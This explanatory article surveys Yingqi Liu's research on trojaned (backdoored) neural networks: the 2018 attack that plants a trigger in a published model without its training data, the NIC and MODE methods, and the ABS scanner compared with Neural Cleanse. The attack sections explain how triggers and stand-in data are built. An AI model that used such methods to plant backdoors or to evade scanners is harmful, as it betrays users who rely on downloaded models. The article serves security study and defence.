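# Yingqi Liu's research on trojaned neural networks

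## Liu's career, co-authors and background in program analysis

Yingqi Liu is a computer scientist who studies trojaned neural networks, in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. Liu began this work as a doctoral student at Purdue University, first building a trojan attack and then tools to detect such attacks, and has since moved to Microsoft.

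A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how strongly each neuron affects the neurons in the next layer.

Suppose an office downloads a network from a public site to recognise its staff at the door. The network does well in every test, but whoever trained it made it identify anyone as the director if the photograph has a small coloured square in the corner. This network is a trojaned model, and its hidden behaviour is a trojan, or backdoor. The square is the trigger, and "the director" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. A network without a trojan is a clean model. Ordinary testing will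 not distinguish a trojaned model from a clean one, because testers who do not know about the square will not think to add it to a test photograph.

Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, describes one problem for attackers and one for users. An attacker usually has no access to the network's training data, so needs a way to plant a trojan without it. A user needs a quick way to scan networks that strangers have published.

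### Education and career

Liu's CV, written shortly before the end of the doctorate, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from China University of Mining and Technology (September 2011 to June 2015), with an exchange term at Iowa State University in early 2014. Liu entered Purdue's PhD programme in August 2015 and was a teaching assistant for courses in object-oriented programming and compilers until December 2016. According to the CV, the research assistantship began in January 2017, but Liu's first research project at Purdue began in September 2015 and the work on planting trojans in November 2016.

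In the summer of 2019, Liu interned at the US branch of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, researching trojans in recurrent networks, which process a sequence such as a sentence one element at a time. From January 2020, Liu took part in TrojAI, a competition in which the US research agency IARPA had teams distinguish trojaned models from clean ones.

Liu expected to receive a PhD in December 2022. As of June 2026, the faculty page of Liu's adviser, Xiangyu Zhang, gave 2023 as the graduation year and listed Liu as a research scientist at Microsoft.

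Two papers from November 2024, both from a group named Microsoft Security AI Research, list Liu as an author. The matching name and employer link them to the Purdue graduate. Bulut, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SecEncoder*, trained a language model from scratch on security logs, the automatic records of events such as sign-ins. Their largest version has 1.1 billion parameters and took about four weeks to train. Bulut, Tamersoy and colleagues (2024), in *TIPS*, used SecEncoder to pick a varied sample of an application's logs. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model, to compare the sample with the known habits of a particular group of attackers. The system ranks applications by how urgently an analyst should look at them. The team reports an F-1 score of 0.90 for spotting malicious applications (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms) and an 87% cut in the analysts' backlog.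 Both papers use language models to defend ordinary computer systems, whereas in the Purdue work the network itself was under suspicion. Neither paper is about trojans in networks.

### Co-authors

Zhang, a Purdue computer science professor who specialises in AI security, software analysis and cyber forensics, co-authored every paper from the Purdue years in Liu's CV. Most of Liu's other frequent co-authors were also Zhang's students.

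Shiqing Ma finished a PhD under Zhang in 2019, then held a post at Rutgers and is, according to Zhang's list, an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ma was first author and Liu second author of the two debugging and detection papers described below. Ma also co-authored Liu's 2018 attack paper and Liu's 2019 paper on the ABS scanner.

Among Liu's co-authors, Guangyu Shen matters most for questions of credit. Shen marks four papers from 2021 and 2022, all about detecting trojans, as equal work by Shen and Liu, so it would be a mistake to credit those later methods to Liu alone. Shen joined Google DeepMind in September 2026 and works there on reducing misaligned behaviour in frontier models.

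Guanhong Tao wrote papers with Liu from 2018 onwards, often as first author. According to Shen's list of guest lectures, Tao was a professor at the University of Utah teaching machine learning security in October 2025. Siyuan Cheng was first author and Liu second author of a 2021 paper on a subtler kind of trojan attack. Cheng joined the TrojAI team in September 2022, towards the end of Liu's doctorate. According to a personal page that may be out of date, Cheng is still a doctoral student under Zhang.

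Liu's papers with the Purdue group kept appearing after Liu left, until at least 2024. Two from 2023 are *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, with Shiwei Feng as first author, and *PELICAN*, with Zhuo Zhang as first author. The *Yingqi Liu* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is unreliable for counting Liu's publications because it mixes several people of that name. It includes papers by others on image restoration and on China's car industry.

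### From programs to networks

Liu's research began in program analysis, the study of how to work out what a program does, and where it goes wrong, from its code and the values it computes as it runs. The earliest paper in Liu's CV, from 2013, when Liu was still an undergraduate, is on fault localization, which means finding the statement that makes a program produce a wrong result. The paper combined Bayesian statistics with program slicing, which keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen value. If a payroll program prints the wrong total, slicing on the total removes every line that can't affect it, so the programmer has less to search. The dblp bibliography lists four more papers on testing and debugging from 2012 to 2015. They are probably Liu's too, because Shujuan Jiang, a co-author of the 2013 paper, co-authored all four.

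Liu's first project at Purdue was on program tuning, which means choosing the numerical settings that affect how well a program works. Liu helped build a system that inserts extra code into a program, runs copies of it hundreds of times with different settings, and collects the results to find a good combination. Liu mentions a large piece of drone software as one program the system could tune. The resulting paper, *White-box Program Tuning*, came out in 2019. "White-box" means that the tuner has access to the inside of the program as it runs, whereas a black-box tuner has only the final output.

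Zhang argues that such methods can be applied to AI because a neural network is essentially a program. Its neurons are variables, its layers are phases of the computation, and its activations for a given input are the program's state during that run. Decades of work on comparing the states of good and bad runs should therefore be useful.

The group knew the analogy had a weak point, which is that finding a fault in a network and fixing it are separate problems. A programmer who finds a faulty line can rewrite it, but nobody can repair a network this way, because a mistake usually involves many neurons and the meaning of any one weight is obscure.

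Liu co-authored four papers that develop the analogy. LAMP (2017) uses derivatives to trace how the results of graph-based learning algorithms depend on their input data. TRADER (2020) debugs a recurrent network by looking for the point where its internal traces diverge. MODE and NIC both depend on reading a network's inner layers, as Liu's scanners later did.

### MODE: comparing internal states to find an error

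In *MODE*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) count a network as buggy if better training data could raise its accuracy on some output label. They treat two cases. A label is under-fitted if accuracy on it is below a threshold on both the training data and new data. It is over-fitted if training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by more than a set margin, which means the network has learned quirks of its training examples.

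Take a network that reads handwritten digits and often mistakes other digits for a 1. MODE first has to choose a layer to examine, since early layers respond to primitive features that many digits share and late layers to features so abstract that the fault is hard to isolate. Starting from the input, it cuts the network off after each layer in turn, freezes the weights up to that point, attaches a new output layer and trains only the new part. This gives a measure of what the features at that depth can do. Once a further layer barely changes the predictions, MODE stops and takes the layer before it. (For over-fitting it works backwards from the output.)

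The weights in the new output layer then serve as a measure of importance. If *w* is the weight from neuron *i* to the label "1", scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a large positive *w* means that the presence of that neuron's feature counts in favour of a 1, and a large negative *w* that its absence does. The full list of these weights is a heat map. MODE makes one heat map from the images that the network correctly classified as 1, and another from the images that it wrongly classified as 1, and subtracts:

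difference for neuron *i* = importance in the wrong cases − importance in the correct cases.

Neurons with a large positive difference are suspected of causing the errors, because they matter only when the network's output is wrong. Similarly, a programmer debugging software might find a variable that has an odd value only in the runs that fail.

MODE repairs the network by training it further on selected images. It scores each candidate image by multiplying its activations at the chosen layer by the differences, neuron by neuron, and adding up the products. For the digit 1, it gives priority to images of a 1 that lack the suspect features, so that further training weakens the link between those features and the label. It mixes the selected images with random ones in a ratio of one to three. When Ma and colleagues raised the selected share to 45%, the network soon over-fitted and accuracy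 fell.

On one digit network, accuracy for the worst digit rose from 74% to 94% after five minutes of retraining. The rival approach, retraining on unselected images from generative networks, reached about 83% after an hour with the best of 14 generators. Retraining on the misclassified images alone gave 80%. Across 15 networks for digits and small pictures of clothing, average accuracy on the worst label rose from 75% to 93%, compared with 85% for the rival approach.

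Part of that gap may come from MODE having real images to choose from, since the team trained these networks on only 30% of the available data and kept half of the data back for repairs. A second experiment is more convincing because both methods drew the same number of images from the same reserve. On a face recognition network with an over-fitted label, MODE raised overall accuracy from 76% to 88%, while random selection raised it to 79%, so the choice of images seems to help. But a model that guesses a person's age group remained inaccurate after MODE's repair, improving only from 33% to 46%.

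### NIC: checking each run against learned rules

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses errors that an attacker causes deliberately, rather than the unintended ones that MODE looks for. Its main target is the adversarial sample, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Unlike a trojan, an adversarial sample doesn't require tampering with the network itself. But an input that carries a trojan's trigger also lets an attacker cause a wrong answer at will, and the team included such inputs among their 11 attacks.

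The idea again comes from software. An invariant is a condition that holds on every correct run of a program. In a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a programmer might check that the input is not negative and that the function was called from one of the two places in the program that should call it. If either check fails, something has gone wrong, even if the programmer did not foresee that particular error.

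Ma and colleagues looked for counterparts to these two checks in neural networks. An attack can give a layer's neurons activations of unusual size, which is like a variable with a forbidden value. Or it can disturb provenance, their term for the relation between the neurons active in one layer and those active in the next, which is like a call from the wrong place. Nobody can write the correct rule for either by hand, so NIC learns both from ordinary inputs in the following steps.

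1. It runs benign training images through the network and records the activations at each layer. For each layer it then trains a one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around normal examples and needs no examples of attacks. This is the value invariant.
2. For provenance, the obvious course would be to model the activations of two neighbouring layers jointly. One of the test networks had a layer of 802,816 neurons, which makes that hopeless. NIC instead uses the device from MODE: it cuts the network off at a layer, freezes it and trains a new output layer, which gives a set of label probabilities based on the features available at that depth.
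3. It joins the probabilities from each pair of neighbouring layers and trains another one-class classifier on the result. This is the provenance invariant.
4. When a new input arrives, NIC computes how well it fits every invariant, and a final classifier combines the scores into a verdict.

The paper illustrates the third step with a network that tells birds, bats and dogs apart. With a normal image, an early layer that detects wings and fur may indicate a bat, and the next layer, which detects only "two wings", may indicate a bird. NIC would treat a jump from dog to bird between neighbouring layers as suspicious, because normal images don't produce one.

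With 100 attack samples for each attack and model, NIC caught every gradient-based sample (those made by following the network's own derivatives) on three digit-recognition networks, and most of those on harder image sets, generally over 90%. It also caught every input with a trojan trigger on two digit-recognition networks and one face-recognition network. Feature squeezing, a rival method that compares the network's answers on an image and simplified copies of it, caught between 67% and 82% of the trigger inputs. NIC detected the trojans because activations looked normal up to the layer that the attacker had retrained, where the predictions changed abruptly and violated the provenance invariant.

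NIC's drawback is its false alarm rate, which stayed below 5% on the digit, face and small-object networks but ranged from about 7% to 16% on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. At the upper end, NIC would flag roughly one normal photograph in six, so nearly all of its alarms would be false where real attacks are rare.

Attackers who know about the detector are harder to stop, because NIC is itself built from classifiers, which they can also attack. The team therefore trained several versions, each on activations put through a different random transformation, and picked among them at run time. On digit images, an attacker with full knowledge of the method then needed alterations 1.4 times as large on average, and took 1,200 times as long to compute them. The extra time is impressive but may not last, because NIC favours transformations that deny the attacker useful gradients,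 and Ma and colleagues themselves cite work by Athalye and others showing that attackers can approximate missing gradients. The team aimed only to make attacks much harder, and considered complete prevention out of reach.

NIC also catches trojans late. It checks inputs one by one while the network is in use, so it can raise an alarm only once somebody presents the trigger. The office in the earlier example would want to know about a trojan before installing the network at the door.

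## The 2018 experiments on planting a trojan in a published model

Liu's first work on trojans was an attack. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2017), Liu, Ma and colleagues showed that someone who downloads a trained network can plant a trojan in it without seeing any of its training data. The paper came out as a Purdue technical report, and the team presented an expanded version in February 2018 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The work is a demonstration in which the team devised the attack, chose the networks and measured the results themselves.

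### Why downloaded networks are a risk

Many users lack the time, data or equipment to train a large network, so they download one trained by someone else. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues gave the example of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recognition network, which had over 16,000 downloads in two months. Users had no way to validate what they downloaded. An analyst can look for a trojan in an ordinary program by reading its code, but a network has only its weights to inspect.

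The paper illustrates the danger with a "conjectured" scenario. A company publishes a network for driving an unmanned vehicle. An attacker downloads it, alters the weights so that the vehicle makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road but otherwise drives normally, and republishes it.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied a more powerful attacker who controls the training, such as a cloud company that a customer pays to train a network. This attacker can poison the training data by adding copies of some images with the trigger and a false label, so that the network learns the trojan along with its normal task. Gu and colleagues made a traffic-sign network classify over 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the clean network's. They also photographed a real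 stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Liu's attacker has full access to the finished network but has no training data and plays no part in the training. Many people online are in this position, because publishers often share a network but withhold its data for privacy or copyright reasons. Liu and colleagues do not cite *BadNets*, which appeared in August 2017. The earlier trojan attacks they do discuss, like the one in *BadNets*, required control of the training.

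### How the attack works

The attacker begins by making a trigger. They choose its shape and position, such as a logo in the corner of a photograph, and pick a neuron in one of the network's inner layers. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the colours inside the shape to maximise that neuron's activation. In the paper's illustration, adjusting the logo raises the activation from 0.1 to 10.

An arbitrary logo would be easier for the attacker to use as the trigger, but it tends to affect most neurons slightly and none strongly. To make the network respond to it, the attacker would have to enlarge many weights, which would make the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues compare their method to scanning a person's brain for something that already excites them, instead of training the person to remember something new.

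Next, the attacker creates substitutes for the missing training data. The attacker needs these to preserve the network's normal behaviour while changing its weights. For each person a face network can identify, the attacker starts with an average of many public face photographs and uses a similar search to alter it until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. The image rarely looks like the person, but it serves much the same purpose in retraining as a real photograph.

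Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. Each stand-in image appears twice, once plain with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. In the office example, the stand-in for a receptionist would be labelled as the receptionist when plain and as the director when it carries the coloured square. Retraining strengthens the link from the chosen neuron to "the director". It also weakens other links to that label, because without this the network might identify ordinary colleagues as the director. The attacker can leave the earlier layers unchanged, which saves a lot of computing.

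### Results on five applications

Liu and colleagues tried the attack on five networks, four of which assign labels. In the table, "original" inputs come from the data that accompanied each network, and "outside" inputs are similar data the team collected elsewhere.

| Network | Accuracy on normal inputs after the attack | Fall in accuracy | Attack success, original inputs | Attack success, outside inputs |
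|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 75.4% | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 96% | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.6% | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 75.5% | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The paper's commentary on these results gives 75.4% as the clean face network's accuracy. This must be a mistake, because the detailed face results list 75.4% as the trojaned network's accuracy after a fall of 2.6 points, which means the clean network scored 78.0%.

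For faces, the outside images are the easier test. They show people the network was not trained to identify, so a clean network labels them more or less arbitrarily and with low confidence. A trigger can override such a label more easily than the correct label for a familiar face. The 95.5% figure is also for the most successful of three trigger shapes. A square reached 86.8%, and a watermark spread across the whole image only 59.1%. Success on familiar faces fell from 98.8% with an opaque trigger to 36.2% with the most transparent one, which people were least likely to notice.

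The other triggers suited their inputs. For speech, the trigger was a short "sss" at the start of a recording of a spoken digit. The age network classified a woman over 60 as a child of two or under when its trigger was added to her photograph. The sentence network classifies sentences as positive or negative, and its trigger was the sequence "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles", "ruthless". The team tried to choose neutral words, though "sparkles" and "ruthless" are hardly neutral. The 90.8% for this network is less impressive than it looks, because there are only two possible answers and some sentences would be labelled "positive", the target label, without any trojan.

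The fifth network steers a car in a simulator. It outputs a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1, so the team measured error using the squared differences between its angles and the correct ones. On ordinary stretches the error was 0.018, the same as before the attack. It rose to 0.393 when the trigger, a particular roadside billboard, was in view. The team had retrained the network to turn slightly right at the billboard, and because one wrong turn affects everything that follows, the car left the track.

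A user who adapts a trojaned network to a new task may inherit part of the trojan. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of their trojaned age network to recognise gender. Its accuracy was 76.2% on normal photographs but 56.0%, close to chance, on photographs with the trigger. A clean network adapted in the same way scored 76.7% without the trigger and 74.8% with it. The old target label no longer exists after retraining, so the attacker can disrupt the new network but cannot choose its answer. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect when they retrained a trojaned US traffic sign network to recognise Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

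### Evidence for the role of inner neurons

According to Liu and colleagues, the attack works because the trigger strongly excites an inner neuron, which retraining then ties to the target label. In one of several comparisons on the face network, they aimed the trigger directly at the output neuron for the target label, and it succeeded on 18.7% of original images, against 100% for an inner neuron. Some of this gap may come from the lack of retraining, because no layers follow the output neuron and the attacker has nothing to retrain.

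A better comparison keeps the retraining the same and varies only the inner neuron. For a neuron chosen at random, the search found no trigger that raised the activation above 0, and attack success on original images was 47.4%. For a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it, the activation reached 107 and attack success was 91.6%. Accuracy on normal images was also higher, at 71.7% compared with 57.3%.

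On outside images, however, the attack with the random neuron succeeded 99.7% of the time. Retraining alone is apparently enough to make the network respond to a stamp on a face it wasn't trained to recognize. The excited neuron matters when the trigger has to override a correct answer the network would otherwise give.

The team first tried to attack the face network with incremental learning, which teaches a network new examples while changing its weights as little as possible. They trained the network on public photographs with the trigger added. The attack succeeded on 99% of such photographs but only 36% of the original images, because the small changes could not outweigh what the network had already learned about familiar faces. This supports the use of stand-in data, which lets the attacker make larger changes without losing the network's normal behaviour.

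Targeting more neurons did not help. In the face network, a trigger aimed at one neuron succeeded on 86.8% of original images, while a trigger aimed at every neuron in the layer succeeded on 53.4%. In the smaller speech network, both approaches reached 100%. Gu and colleagues did not target any particular neuron in their attack, but still found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. If trojans often concentrate in a few neurons, a defender could look for trojans by testing neurons one at a time, which is the idea behind Liu's later scanner, ABS.

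### How long the attack takes

The paper says that the attack can trojan "a very complex model within a single day". Its timings contradict this for the face network, the largest of the five. Making the trigger took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218 minutes, but generating the stand-in images took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The 2017 report contains the same mismatch. In their slides, Liu and colleagues correctly give the time for this network as "several days".

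The images took so long to generate because the attacker needs them for every label, and the face network has 2,622, one for each person it can identify. The claim also holds for the other networks. The attacks on the speech and age networks took about seven hours each, and those on the sentence attitude and driving networks took under two. Even the slowest attack needed little computing power, since the team ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor. The paper estimates that training a network from scratch usually takes weeks to months.

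### The proposed defence and the real-world risk

The paper suggests detecting a trojaned network by collecting its wrong answers on normal inputs and checking whether they cluster on one label. Retraining biases the network towards the target label, so it should also give that label in some of its ordinary mistakes. The clean face recognition network's mistakes were spread almost evenly over its labels, while among the trojaned version's mistakes the target label was noticeably more common than the others. Liu and colleagues write that their other trojaned networks showed similar patterns, but they plotted only this one and did not measure how often the check would be correct.

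The check turned out to be unreliable. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues reported in *Neural Cleanse* that it consistently failed on one of their trojaned networks, a traffic-sign classifier. They had planted the trojan by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, so the check may still work better against Liu's own attack. It is also likely to raise false alarms, because a clean network can favour one label, as the digit classifier in the MODE example did when it mistook other digits for a 1.

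Wang and colleagues gave the attack some outside support when they examined two trojaned face networks shared by Liu's team and reported attack success rates of 99.9% and 97.6%. They also found that much smaller patterns elsewhere in the image set off the same trojans. They attribute this to the attack's side effects on neurons it didn't target, which make the network respond to a wider range of triggers than the attacker intended.

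Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether an attacker could get a trojaned network to users. They inspected the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained networks, and found 22 listings without a hash, the digital fingerprint that lets a user check that a file has not changed. One well-known network had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets* also reports weaknesses in a second repository, the Keras library. Better hash checks would stop someone from swapping a file in transit, but not the attacker in Liu's scenario, who republishes the altered network openly and can supply a valid hash for it.

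So the attack is feasible, and in 2017 an attacker would have had ways to distribute a trojaned model. Liu and colleagues report no case outside their own experiments, and they chose the networks, triggers and target labels, so their success rates cannot be used to estimate the chance that a given download is trojaned. They came closest to a real test with two image networks from a public sharing site. By including a public dataset in the retraining, they made trojaned versions that scored higher on that dataset than the originals, and they argued that the better scores might attract users. They did not upload these versions, for security and ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether users would have chosen them.

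## Laboratory tests of a scanner that stimulates single neurons

The 2018 attack linked one strongly excited neuron to the target label. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) present a scanner that looks for such a neuron, which they call a compromised neuron. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the medical technique of applying a current to part of the brain and observing the effect. The user supplies the network and at least one clean input for each label. ABS needs neither the trigger nor the training data, so a user can scan a network before installing it.

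### How ABS works

Liu and colleagues explain the method using a network that tells aeroplanes from cars and has a trojan whose target label is "car". On an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, one inner neuron has an activation of 20. Adding the trigger raises the activation to 70, and the network then labels the photograph "car". ABS can discover this effect without the trigger.

1. It runs a clean image through the network and records every activation.
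2. It picks one inner neuron and holds the rest of that layer at the recorded values. It then sets the neuron to a range of activations and records how the output for each label changes. In the example, the "car" output has a sharp peak when the neuron is near 70. Another neuron in the same layer produces no peak.
3. It does the same for every inner neuron and every clean image, and selects the neurons that most strongly raise one label for all the images.
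4. For each selected neuron, it uses trigger inversion to find a pattern that produces the high activation when stamped on an image. In the example, the pattern moves the neuron from 20 to 70, which raises the "car" output from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's answer to "car".
5. It stamps the pattern on clean images that it did not use in the search. If the network labels these as cars too, it probably has a trojan.

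One image per label can be enough because a trojan has to work on any input, so the peak should appear whichever image ABS starts from.

To rank the neurons in step 3, ABS measures how far each neuron can lift each label:

lift = highest output for the label as the neuron varies − output for the label before any change.

For each label, the scanner takes the smallest lift a neuron produces over all images of other labels, so a neuron scores well only if it works on every one of those images. The scanner then ranks neurons by the gap between their highest-scoring label and the runner-up. This filters out neurons that respond to an ordinary feature shared by several labels, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

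A high rank is not proof of a trojan, because ABS can set a neuron to a value that no real image would produce. In one trojaned digit network, a clean neuron and a compromised neuron had similar curves. But no input raised the clean neuron above 1.8, too little to lift the label, whereas inputs with the trigger raised the compromised neuron to 10.4. Trigger inversion tests whether an image can produce the required activation. The search minimises

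cost = *a* × (change in the layer's other neurons) − *b* × (activation of the chosen neuron) + *c* × (size of the pattern),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. Most clean neurons respond to the same parts of an image as other neurons do, so the search cannot raise one of them alone. To find triggers that alter the whole image, such as photo filters, ABS searches for a simple transformation of the image instead of a patch.

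In principle, ABS could calculate the curves in step 2 exactly. In the networks the team studied, a neuron outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. As ABS raises the chosen neuron's output, the output of each neuron in the next layer therefore follows a straight line, with a bend where that neuron switches on or off. If that layer has *N* neurons, there can be *N* bends. Each straight stretch can gain another *N* bends in the following layer, so after *k* layers there can be about *N*^*k*. With 100 neurons per layer, three layers can produce about a million bends. The exact version took hours to scan a complex network.

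ABS therefore samples the curves, trying a limited number of activations and running the rest of the network for each. Where three neighbouring points aren't in a straight line, it adds more points between them. A narrow peak could still fall between samples, so ABS samples the curves for different labels at slightly different places. A peak missed on one curve will often show up as a bend on another.

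### Results on 321 networks

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, covering seven network structures and six datasets. Most earlier studies had used fewer than ten networks. The team trained 170 of the trojaned networks and 140 of the clean ones. Another three trojaned networks came from Liu's 2018 attack, and the remaining four came from other groups, three from *BadNets* and one from *Neural Cleanse*.

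The score for each network is the share of clean test inputs that the inverted trigger moves to the target label. Most groups of trojaned networks scored 100%, and the lowest scored 77%. The lowest was a road-sign detector from *BadNets* whose trigger was a picture of a bomb; the clean detector scored 5%. The highest score for a clean network was 80%, in two network structures trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Trojaned networks with the same structures scored 90% or more.

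No single cut-off would separate all the trojaned networks from the clean ones, because some clean networks scored above the trojaned road-sign detector. ABS instead compares a network's best score with the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same network, and flags the network if its best score is an outlier. Liu and colleagues report only the raw scores, because the final verdicts depend on the settings. Their claim of a detection rate above 90% in most cases is therefore based on the scores, and they give no false alarm rate.

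The scores are also coarse, because with one image for each of CIFAR-10's ten labels, a single image changes the score by at least ten percentage points. On the ABS code page, Liu says that using more images can make the results more stable, and supplies a set of 50. The page also includes 20 clean and 21 trojaned networks, so others can repeat part of the experiment.

In a smaller test, the team ran ABS on generated images instead of real ones, producing them the same way as in the 2018 attack. Only three of 23 trojaned networks scored below 80%.

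Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from the Caffe Model Zoo without knowing whether any had a trojan. One network for guessing age scored 88%, while the next highest of its kind scored 57%. They called it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but could not conclude more from the scan without knowing how its makers had trained it.

### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

The main rival was Neural Cleanse, an earlier scanner that does not examine individual neurons to find a trojan. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that moves almost all clean images to that label. In the office example, a small square is enough to turn anyone into the director, whereas turning everyone into the receptionist would take a much larger patch. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is unusually small. It measures this with an anomaly index:

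index = distance of the patch size from the median size ÷ (1.4826 × the median of all such distances).

An index above 2 for a small patch counts as evidence of a trojan. Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks, which all had an index above 3, and on their clean counterparts, which were all below 2.

Liu and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse can mistake an ordinary feature for a trigger. They trojaned a CIFAR-10 network so that it classified images with a yellow rectangle as aeroplanes. From different random starting points, Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a wing-like pattern the other 40%. They also found that Neural Cleanse needs many images. For triggers covering 6% of the image, they report that its detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per label.

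The table gives the ranges across the network structures the team trained on two datasets. "Patterns" are patches and slight changes to the pixels.

| Dataset and trigger | ABS, one image per label: average score | Neural Cleanse, one image per label: share detected | Neural Cleanse, all training images: share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patterns | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| CIFAR-10, filters | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
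| Traffic signs, patterns | 98–100% | 22–33% | 60–78% |
| Traffic signs, filters | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

Liu and colleagues label all these figures "detection accuracy", but the ABS figures are average scores and the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of trojaned networks it detected. This makes the comparison less exact than it looks, but it doesn't account for the gap, because every group of trojaned networks scored higher under ABS than the highest-scoring clean network of the same type.

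The size of the triggers also favoured ABS. In the team's tests on one CIFAR-10 structure, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. ABS also has a size limit, which the user sets. The team set it to 6%, about the size of most of their triggers. With that limit, the score for triggers covering 14% of the image was only 33%, but raising the limit to 14% increased it to 85%. The team did not report how clean networks score with a higher limit, although a larger pattern should also override a clean network's answer more easily.

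Wang and colleagues had reported that their method could detect much larger triggers, covering up to 18% of the image on a digit network and 39% on a face network with 1,283 labels. Their tests were easier because they used plain white squares as triggers and large sets of clean images.

ABS was faster in every comparison. On the deepest traffic-sign network, which has 110 layers, it took 26 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. On the face networks from the 2018 attack, it took about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours because it was checking 2,622 labels one by one. This time-out does not mean Neural Cleanse fails on large networks, because Wang and colleagues had already detected the trojans in two such networks with a quicker version that drops unlikely labels early.

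### Features in clean networks that act like triggers

Liu and colleagues examined high-scoring clean CIFAR-10 networks and found that the inverted patterns looked like deer antlers. Most of the deer in the dataset have antlers, so some networks learn to associate antlers very strongly with deer. Stamping the pattern on a photograph of something else can make the network classify it as a deer. An attacker could use this behaviour much as they would use a trojan, even though nobody planted it.

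The Purdue group's follow-up, *EX-RAY* (2021), is meant to distinguish planted triggers from such features. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a network label cats as deer. EX-RAY searches for the smallest set of inner neurons whose activations, when swapped between cat and deer images, also swap the images' labels. These neurons represent the natural difference between cats and deer. EX-RAY then compares plain cat images with cat images that carry the pattern. If mostly the same neurons account for this difference, the pattern is probably a natural deer feature. According to the final report on TrojAI, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), EX-RAY improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Zhang and Shen co-authored the report.

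Liu also co-authored a wider study of these features, first released as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In the 2024 conference version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 clean networks from trusted sources and found 315 trigger-like weaknesses, with at least one in every network. In a widely used image network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the chosen label on about 94% of 50,000 test photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a clean language network misjudge 90% of film reviews.

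On the same networks, ABS found 53 of these weaknesses and Neural Cleanse found 24. They are false alarms in a check for tampering, but they are useful for judging whether an attacker could exploit the network. However, ABS missed most of the weaknesses that the wider search found.

Tao and colleagues think the main cause is the composition of the training data. Most of the patterns they found on three CIFAR-10 networks still worked over 70% of the time on networks with different structures but the same training data. This evidence is indirect, because they did not remove a suspect feature, such as antlers, to see whether the weakness disappeared. They partly fixed the weakness in one network by retraining it on correctly labeled images carrying such patches, which cut the patches' success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered its accuracy by two points.

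According to the study, these weaknesses are as dangerous as planted trojans. Reese and colleagues disagree. They searched for patches in traffic-sign networks from one round of TrojAI and found that those exploiting natural weaknesses were less reliable than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. The results may differ partly because the networks in the TrojAI round had some training against adversarial samples, which Tao and colleagues found gives limited protection.

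### What happens if ABS's assumptions fail

ABS assumes that each target label has one trigger, which works on any input. If a trigger makes the network misidentify only receptionists as the director, the inverted pattern will fail on photographs of everyone else and the score will stay low. Liu and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 network that had ten triggers, each affecting only one kind of image. With five extra images per label, ABS found nine of the ten. But clean networks also scored 100% for "deer", again because of antlers, so the change made false alarms more likely. The team did not try to detect trojans that need a combination of triggers, any one of which may have no effect alone.

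ABS also depends on a single neuron's activation being enough to reveal the trojan. If several neurons have to be active together, none will produce a peak alone, and ABS will have no candidate to test. Scanning groups of neurons could solve this, but even scanning only pairs would mean testing 499,500 of them in a layer of 1,000 neurons.

To test whether an attacker could exploit this, the team trained CIFAR-10 networks to spread the trojan over many neurons, or to keep activations close to normal when the trigger was present. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons per network instead of the usual ten. This is encouraging, but the team designed the attacks itself and stopped strengthening them once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by more than three points. The team also expected that ABS might fail on triggers that change an image in more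 complex ways than the two Instagram filters it tested. Liu took up this problem in later scanners.

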